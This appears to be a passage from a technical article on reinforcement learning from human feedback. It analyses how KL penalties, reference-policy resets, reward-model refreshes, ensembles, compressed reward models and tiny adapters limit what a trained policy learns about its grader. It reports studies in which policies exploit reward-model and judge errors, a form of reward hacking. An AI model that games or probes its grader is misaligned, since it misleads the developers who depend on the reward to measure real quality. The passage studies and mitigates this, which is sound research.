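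A test would need a judge whose tastes the experimenters know, such as a gold model with a planted fondness for hedged answers. They could train four groups of policies:

- one against a fixed reward model,
- one against a fixed reward model with as many comparisons as the refreshed ones receive in total,
- one against reward models refreshed with the judge's new comparisons,
- one against reward models refreshed only with automatically labeled exploits.

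Each reward model would also get its own planted error. After training all groups to the same KL divergence from the original policy, the experimenters would reconstruct the rewards from the policies' probabilities. If the argument is right, policies refreshed by the judge should reveal the most about the judge's preference for hedging and little about the errors planted in earlier reward models. The argument would be wrong if these policies revealed no more about that preference than policies trained on the same number of comparisons collected at the start.

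### Replacing the reference policy

A reference reset replaces the reference policy with the current policy, and training then continues. The reward model stays the same, but the KL penalty now measures the distance from a policy that has already been trained against that reward model.

Suppose that training reaches the best policy in every round and the developers reset the reference after each one. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the first round gives

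π₁(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1". The second round starts from π₁ and multiplies by the same factor again:

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · e^(r(y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(2r(y)/β).

After k rounds the exponent is k·r(y)/β, which equals r(y)/(β/k), so k rounds at weight β have the same optimum as one run at weight β/k. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

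Resets therefore weaken the limits a KL penalty places on leakage. The table applies the formula with β = 1 in every round to the earlier example, in which one of four equally likely answers earns a reward of 1.

| Rounds | Equivalent β | Rewarded answer given | Bits that one answer reveals | KL from the latest reference, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 47.5% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 71.1% | 0.68 | 0.16 |
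| 3 | 0.33 | 87.0% | 1.24 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 94.8% | 1.62 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 98.0% | 1.83 | 0.02 |

After five rounds, an answer reveals 1.83 of the 2 bits needed to identify the rewarded answer. A developer who tracked only the KL divergence from the latest reference would see it fall to 0.02 bits. This divergence no longer limits leakage, because the bound requires a reference policy chosen independently of the reward, and every reference after the first depends on the reward. The divergence from the original policy still gives a valid bound. The differential-privacy guarantee also weakens, because five rounds multiply ε by five.

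If the developers refresh the reward model at each reset, the scores in the exponent add up:

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^((r₁(y) + … + r_k(y))/β).

Resetting the reference policy and refreshing the reward model in each of k rounds ideally produces the best policy for the average of all k reward models at KL weight β/k. Preferences shared by all the versions grow in proportion to k, while independent errors grow only in proportion to √k. After four rounds, the shared part is four times as large and the errors are typically twice as large. The policy should therefore reflect the shared preferences more clearly. In practice, the errors are not independent, since later versions usually train on the earlier data too.

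Real training does not follow the formula exactly. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and judged the summaries with a gold model. They compared a run at β = 0.3 that reset the reference every 200 steps with a run at β = 0.06 that never reset it. After 1,200 steps, about where the formula predicts a match, the two policies had similar scores from the reward model used in training, but the policy trained with resets had a much higher gold score. Lowering β gradually without resetting the reference also helped, but not as much.

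Resets also raised the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to human-written ones in three of four models:

| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On general instructions the results were mixed, with resets slightly ahead for one of three model sizes and behind for the other two.

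Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to the path training takes. Within each round, the policy's score levels off and its gradient then shrinks, which indicates the policy has settled where small changes to its weights barely affect the score. They argue that reward models tend to be more accurate in such flat regions than at sharp peaks, and found that the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own answers as the gradient shrank.

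The smallest Pythia model also reached higher gold scores with resets than without them at the same KL divergence from the original policy. More of its divergence may therefore have come from learning behavior the gold model scores highly, and less from exploiting the reward model's errors. If so, resets would have a similar end result to refreshing the reward model, even though they never change it. Ackermann and colleagues did not measure what the policies revealed about the reward model, so this is an inference.

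## What do these limits cost in task performance?

A KL penalty strong enough to hide much about the grader also limits how much the policy can improve. When answers are either right or wrong, this trade-off can be calculated exactly from the formula for the best penalized policy. With a learned reward model, the trade-off has to be measured, because the penalty can raise the quality of the answers as well as limit it.

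### Right-or-wrong answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reference policy gets a prompt right with probability p. The best penalized policy multiplies the probability of every right answer by e^(1/β) and rescales. Its success rate q therefore satisfies

ln [q / (1 − q)] = ln [p / (1 − p)] + 1/β.

The log-odds of success rise by 1/β, whatever the reference policy's success rate. The table shows the result for a hard prompt, where that rate is 1%, and an easier one, where it is 20%.

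| β | Hard prompt, from 1% | KL in bits | Easier prompt, from 20% | KL in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.11 | 65% | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 3.0 | 97% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 6.6 | 99.98% | 2.3 |

With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the policy learns most of the easier prompt and hardly any of the hard one. The penalty therefore mainly reduces performance on tasks the reference policy can rarely do.

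Other training methods may use KL divergence differently, but none can do without it. If a policy raises its success rate on a prompt from p to q, its divergence from the reference is at least

q ln (q/p) + (1 − q) ln [(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The expression is the KL divergence after grouping answers into right and wrong. Grouping cannot increase the divergence, so the expression is a lower bound. The best penalized policy reaches this bound because it does not change the relative probabilities among the right answers or among the wrong ones. Raising the share of right answers from 20% to 80% requires a divergence of at least 0.83 nats, or 1.2 bits.

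One answer reveals at most as many bits about the grader as the policy's KL divergence, so a developer who wants that improvement can't use the theorem to guarantee a limit below 1.2 bits. Using it to guarantee a limit of 0.1 bits would hold the success rate at 36%.

A benchmark's average score can greatly understate the KL divergence needed to improve it. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. If the success rate on every problem had risen from 76% to 91%, the minimum KL divergence would be 0.08 nats per problem. If instead 15% of the problems had gone from 1% to 99%, with the rest unchanged, the minimum would average 0.68 nats per problem.

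### Teaching the task while hiding a quirk

The KL bound also counts changes that every plausible grader would reward, such as correct arithmetic, which reveal nothing about a particular grader. Leakage depends on how much the model learns about the grader's peculiarities along with the skill.

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and either adds or subtracts 0.1 points for hedged wording. The reference policy is right 20% of the time and, independently, hedges half the time. In the optimal policy under the KL penalty, correctness and hedging stay independent, and the log-odds of each shift by its reward divided by β. The last column below shows how much an observer who doesn't know whether the grader rewards or penalizes hedging can learn about this from one answer.

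| β | Right answers | Wording the grader prefers | Bits revealed about the leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 52% | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 62% | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 88% | 0.47 |
| 0.02 | almost 100% | 99% | 0.94 |

In this example, at β = 0.2 the policy has learned nearly all of the task, and an observer can learn almost nothing about the quirk from a single answer. Only 0.04 of the 2.1 bits of total KL divergence concern the quirk. From a hundred answers, however, the observer could name the quirk's direction correctly about 99% of the time.

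The result can fail in two cases. If the reference policy gets the prompt right only once in a million tries, reaching even a 50% success rate requires a β of 0.07, and one answer then reveals 0.28 bits about the reward model's leaning. The result can also fail if the quirk affects the reward as much as the task does. When a judge rejects correct answers about former states, they lose the full reward point, just as wrong answers do, so no β can separate the two.

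### Training on checkable answers

Developers who train on mathematics or code usually set a small penalty or none. Morris and colleagues used none on GSM8K and a weight of 0.001 on harder mathematics. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.04 as a common weight for such tasks. At that weight, the ideal policy would succeed 98.6% of the time on a problem the starting model solves once in a billion attempts, so the penalty hardly limits the success rate training could reach, though it can still affect how fast training gets there. Developers' choice to leave out the penalty isn't evidence that it would have hurt performance, since Morris and colleagues didn't compare training with and without it.

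Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made this comparison in an invented world of text puzzles. In most games, a key opens a locked chest four times in five. In the others, the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. When the lock rarely changes, a good player tries the key twice and then switches. The researchers trained small models from scratch on written games, so they could control how often the models saw a player switch at the right moment. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time.

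The algorithm compares attempts within a group, so the model learns to switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switches and wins. The expected number of such groups in a run can be calculated before training, and it predicted well whether the model would learn to switch. With 10 expected groups, the model learned to switch in about one run in ten, with 35 in about half, and with 80 in about nine in ten. In most runs, it learned to switch for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none.

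A KL penalty of β = 1 raised the number of successful groups a run needed to learn a rule by about half, so a run would need about 53 groups instead of 35 for even odds of learning it. That is a modest increase for such a strong penalty, but the test is lenient, because a rule counts as learned once the probability of switching has risen by more than 5 percentage points. At β = 1 the ideal policy can raise the odds of any single choice at most 2.7-fold, so a run that passed the test could still be far from the best play.

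Dividing each score by the spread of its group, as many algorithms do, also raised the requirement by about half. Doing both required about as much as doing neither. A plausible reason is that the division weakens the penalty, as it seems to have done in Yue and Vance's runs. When 1% of attempts succeed, the standard deviation is 0.1, so the division turns a one-point difference into ten. For very large groups at β = 1, a prompt that starts at 1% would settle near 15% with the division, compared with 2.7% without it. The effect of a published KL weight on task performance is therefore hard to judge without knowing how the scores were treated.

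The puzzle experiments also show how stopping early can prevent a model from learning a skill. When the switch appeared in one out of 232 decisions in the training games, no run learned it on the normal budget, but 15 of 20 runs did with four or eight times the budget. Anyone who had stopped those longer runs at the usual point would have concluded that the skill could not be learned. In runs that never learned the switch, training reduced its small initial probability by between a quarter and a half. By the researchers' fitted formula, halving the length of a run with 80 expected successful groups would cut its chance of learning the switch from 90% to 56%.

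The same arithmetic should apply to rare exploits of a grader's errors, so a short run would prevent the model from learning either rare exploits or rare skills. The experiments used models of at most 85 million parameters and a single kind of puzzle, so the threshold of 35 won't apply in other settings, though the reasoning behind it might.

Two other precautions made runs on the puzzles less likely to learn the switch. The first was splitting one budget into several runs, each restarted from the original model. Without restarts, 9 in 10 seeds ever learned the switch, compared with 3 in 10 when the budget was split into eight shorter runs. When Wolf and colleagues refreshed a reward model, restarting from the original policy protected quality, but on a task that depends on rare successes it could throw away progress. The second precaution was avoiding repeated problems. With the number of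 groups held fixed, 6 of 10 runs learned the switch when each problem appeared once, and all 10 did when each appeared 32 times. But repetition also makes policies memorize verdicts. In Yue and Vance's runs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose by 12 percentage points after the training questions were repeated just once.

Much less training may be enough for skills the model already shows fairly often. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared four models trained by reinforcement learning with their untrained versions on mathematics problems. Given the same text so far, the two versions preferred a different next token at only 1–4% of positions, and the trained model's choice was almost always among the untrained model's top five. When the researchers replaced the untrained model's token with the trained model's at each disagreement,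 accuracy matched the trained model's exactly. This match was guaranteed because the corrected text is what the trained model would have written, so the informative finding is how few tokens differed.

Changing only a few tokens can still produce a large KL divergence. Swapping the probabilities of two tokens at 45% and 40% adds 0.006 nats, while always choosing a token that the reference model chose 30% of the time adds 1.2 nats. Over ten such positions in an answer, the total could be anything from 0.06 to 12 nats.

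Akgül and colleagues used the finding to build a cheaper method, ReasonMaxxer. It samples a few hundred solutions from the untrained model, on problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. It then trains only at positions where the model's prediction of the next token was uncertain, and keeps predictions elsewhere close to the original model's. On six mathematics benchmarks, it matched or beat models trained with full reinforcement learning. A few hundred right-or-wrong verdicts carry at most a few hundred bits of information, compared with hundreds of thousands in an ordinary run. Selecting the problems adds little if it reuses the same verdicts. For this kind of task, severely limiting the information from the grader seems to barely reduce performance. The method can't help with problems the model never solves, and Akgül and colleagues tested it with answer keys, not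 learned reward models.

The effect of removing the penalty also depends on the grader. Two of Yue and Vance's Llama models lost about half their accuracy when trained without a penalty and graded by a lenient judge. When the grader was an answer key that accepted 35% of wrong answers, Llama without a penalty lost only 2.8 points, and Qwen gained 2.0. The judge may have done more harm because its errors, unlike the key's, were not random.

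### Training on learned rewards

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* directly examines what a penalty does when the reward is learned. It compares an ordinary reward model with InfoRM, which compresses each answer into a short, noisy summary before scoring it. An encoder produces a mean and a variance for each number in the summary, and InfoRM draws the numbers at random from that distribution and computes the score from them alone. In training, InfoRM adds a term to the usual loss on human comparisons, proportional to the KL divergence between the summary's distribution and a standard normal one. The summary therefore keeps a feature of the text only if it improves predictions of people's choices enough to offset the increase in that term.

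The researchers trained policies against both reward models, with and without a KL penalty on the policy, and had GPT-4 compare the answers. We can compare the policies by their results against a common opponent. The table shows how many percentage points the opponent's lead (its win rate minus its loss rate) shrank when the researchers added the penalty. Positive numbers mean the penalty improved the answers.

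| Policy | Ordinary reward model, helpfulness | Ordinary, harmlessness | InfoRM, helpfulness | InfoRM, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | −9.9 | +49.5 | −40.0 | +17.1 |
| Llama 3, 8B | −30.6 | +64.9 | −40.6 | +19.7 |
| Mistral, 7B | +5.5 | +54.4 | −22.7 | +15.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | +10.3 | +71.9 | −30.8 | +11.1 |

On harmlessness prompts, where reward hacking was worst, the penalty helped every policy, and it helped most with the ordinary reward model. On helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM showed no visible hacking, adding a penalty to InfoRM made all four policies worse. The two reward models had different opponents, so their results aren't quite on the same scale. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a penalty improves quality when the policy would otherwise exploit the reward model's errors, but mainly blocks improvement when there is little to exploit.

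Policies trained against an ensemble without a KL penalty did better on helpfulness but worse on harmlessness than policies trained against a single reward model with a penalty. This held for all four policies and all three rules for combining scores. An ensemble therefore didn't replace the penalty where hacking was severe.

The extra computing an ensemble needs depends mostly on the size of its members. As a rule of thumb, reading or writing a token takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6. Generating an answer, checking it against the reference policy and updating the policy then take 10 operations per parameter for each token. Each reward model as large as the policy adds 2, so going from one to five raises the total from 12 to 20, or by two-thirds. If each reward model is a twentieth of the policy's size, the increase is only 4%. Memory can matter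 more than computing, since five models with 7 billion parameters need about 70 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with 14 for one.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that the best ensembles were those whose members were pretrained separately, which takes far more compute than the other methods discussed here. WARM instead averages the weights of several reward models into one, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single model. In the InfoRM comparisons, WARM did worse than every ensemble rule, for all four policies and on both kinds of prompt.

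Using more judges doesn't always improve answers either. Yue and Vance scored their trained models on a scale from 0 to 100, where answering "I don't know" to every question earns 50. Trained with a strict jury of five judges, Qwen scored 65.5 and Llama scored 67.6. With four of those judges each used alone at the same strictness, Qwen scored 64.1–68.5 and Llama scored 67.7–71.3. Llama scored 80.7 before this training, so strictness itself lowered its score far more than using five judges instead of one.

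### Limits aimed at the information itself

KL penalties, ensembles and early stopping limit what the policy learns about its grader, but only as a side effect. Some other methods restrict this information more directly, although most were designed for different purposes.

The simplest way to limit probing is to use a coarser reward, which tells the policy only whether an answer passed instead of giving a detailed score. For an idealized estimate of the lost performance, suppose the quality of the reference policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and the policy may move by 0.69 nats (1 bit). With exact scores, the best policy at that distance reaches an average quality of 0.82. If the reward shows only whether an answer is in the top 30%, it reveals at most one bit per answer, and the best policy reaches 0.78, about nine-tenths of the gain. Grading against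 an answer key already works this way. With a learned reward model, pass/fail grading would also hide how much the model overrates the answers it scores highest, but it wouldn't hide a bias that often determines whether an answer passes.

Training the reward model privately protects individual annotators but leaves their shared tastes exposed. Setting ε = 1 reverses 27% of their choices at random. A slight majority preference then appears at 46% of its true strength, and detecting it takes about 4.7 times as many comparisons. For this purpose, Bai and colleagues' first 140,000 comparisons would be as useful as about 30,000 unaltered ones. At ε = 4, a much weaker privacy guarantee, the comparisons lose only about 7% of their usefulness.

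Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of their labels, which corresponds to a privacy parameter of ε = 1.1. Averaging five reward models didn't prevent overoptimization with those labels, so a developer who uses private labels may also need stronger protection against overoptimization. No one has yet measured how much less a trained policy would then reveal about individual annotators.

InfoRM restricts what the reward model keeps about each answer, which did not reduce its accuracy. It did about as well as the ordinary reward model or better on new comparisons like those used in training, and 1.2 to 3.8 points better on RewardBench, which tests other kinds of comparison. A policy trained against InfoRM should have fewer accidental preferences to discover. But InfoRM keeps shared human preferences, so the policy might learn those more clearly. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction on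 a trained policy.

The same work replaces the KL penalty with one based on the summaries. The new penalty measures how far an answer's summary is from those of typical answers before reinforcement learning, and it gives more weight to deviations in directions where typical answers vary little. The policy can change its wording freely as long as the summary stays in the usual range. With this penalty, InfoRM's policies beat those trained with a KL penalty on both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the penalty is computed inside the reward model, so it gives the policy a second signal about how that model represents answers, and it could either increase or reduce leakage.

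Using a grader with no outside knowledge removes the source of the problem. In one set of runs, Yue and Vance used the policy's own votes as the grader. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the model before training. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". This required 24,000 short answers, whereas using a judge required up to 30,720 calls per run.

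Across six combinations of model and dataset, policies trained on their own vote scored 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key (95% interval: 1.1 below to 0.7 above). None of the 18 runs trained on the vote ended with the policy refusing every question, but four of the six answer-key runs on one dataset did. The vote-trained policies still refused to name 9–11% of the former-state capitals they had known, compared with 82–98% under the strictest setting of one judge.

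No judge or annotator supplies verdicts in this method, so the policy can't learn anything about a judge or annotator from the rewards. The only outside information is the choice of cut from 32 options, which carries at most 5 bits. The vote was also fixed before training, so a policy couldn't get more reward by making its answers uniform, as policies did in Ye and colleagues' collapsed runs.

The agreement threshold has to suit the model. Qwen was overconfident on one dataset, where its answers were right half the time only when 29 of 32 samples agreed. With a threshold of 20, it learned to answer nearly everything and scored 3.4 points lower than with the answer key. A threshold of 27 closed the gap, but finding it requires a sample of labelled questions. More knowledgeable graders also improved results slightly. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge raised the score by 2.0 points over the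 vote, and using a judge that saw the correct answers raised it by 3.1. The method has no obvious equivalent for tone or helpfulness, where agreement among a model's own samples doesn't show that people would like the answer.

Choosing among samples at the time of use, without training, also keeps the grader from influencing the model's weights, but it takes extra compute on every request. In the image experiment described earlier, Bhatnagar found that picking the best of 16 images took about 16 times as much compute per prompt as generating one image from the trained model. At that rate, the trained model saves enough compute to offset 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts. People also rated the picked images lower than the trained model's, by 5.5 points in one check and 6.5 in another. Most of the gap came from prompts that specify where objects should go. For those prompts,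 a person looking through eight images from the untrained model found a correct one 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time.

### Thirteen trained numbers

The most drastic restriction is on storage. An ordinary adapter has more room than the rewards can fill, so it doesn't limit what the policy retains. The adapters in Morris and colleagues' experiments were small enough to do so. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

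W + UΣ (v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V come from the strongest directions of W itself, and the P's are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers v, and many layers can share the same ones. The GSM8K result mentioned above, from 76% to 91%, came from training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. With 120 numbers the model reached 95%. Ordinary supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

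The size of the reported gain depends on how the model is tested. In a second evaluation, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raised the score to 91.8%. The performance lost by training so few parameters is clearer on harder problems. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole model, which scored 55.2. Training 196 parameters achieved 87% of that gain.

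The results are also limited to mathematics. Llama models responded much less and hardly improved with fewer than five trained numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the models already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. They also note that Qwen may have seen similar problems before.

The adapter's size, 26 bytes or 208 bits, puts a firm limit on leakage. If the developers fix the original model and the random matrices without looking at the grader, the trained weights can't contain more than 208 bits about it. Unlike the KL bound, this limit doesn't grow with the number of answers written with those weights, and it holds even for an observer who can read them. Picking the best of seven learning rates, as Morris and colleagues did, adds less than 3 bits. The GSM8K run scored 90,000 solutions, so the rewards could have supplied over 400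 times as much information as the adapter can hold.

A 13-number adapter limits how much information the policy can store from training, but not which information. It also doesn't keep the policy close to the reference, since 13 numbers can change every answer the model gives. Like a short training run, it prevents the policy from learning single verdicts before it prevents it from learning categories. Its 208 bits hold at most about 220 unrelated verdicts, but they leave ample room for a doubt about a whole kind of question. Repeating Yue and Vance's experiment with a 13-number adapter would be a good test. The hash grader would show whether the policy still learns single verdicts, and the former-state capitals would show whether it learns a category.
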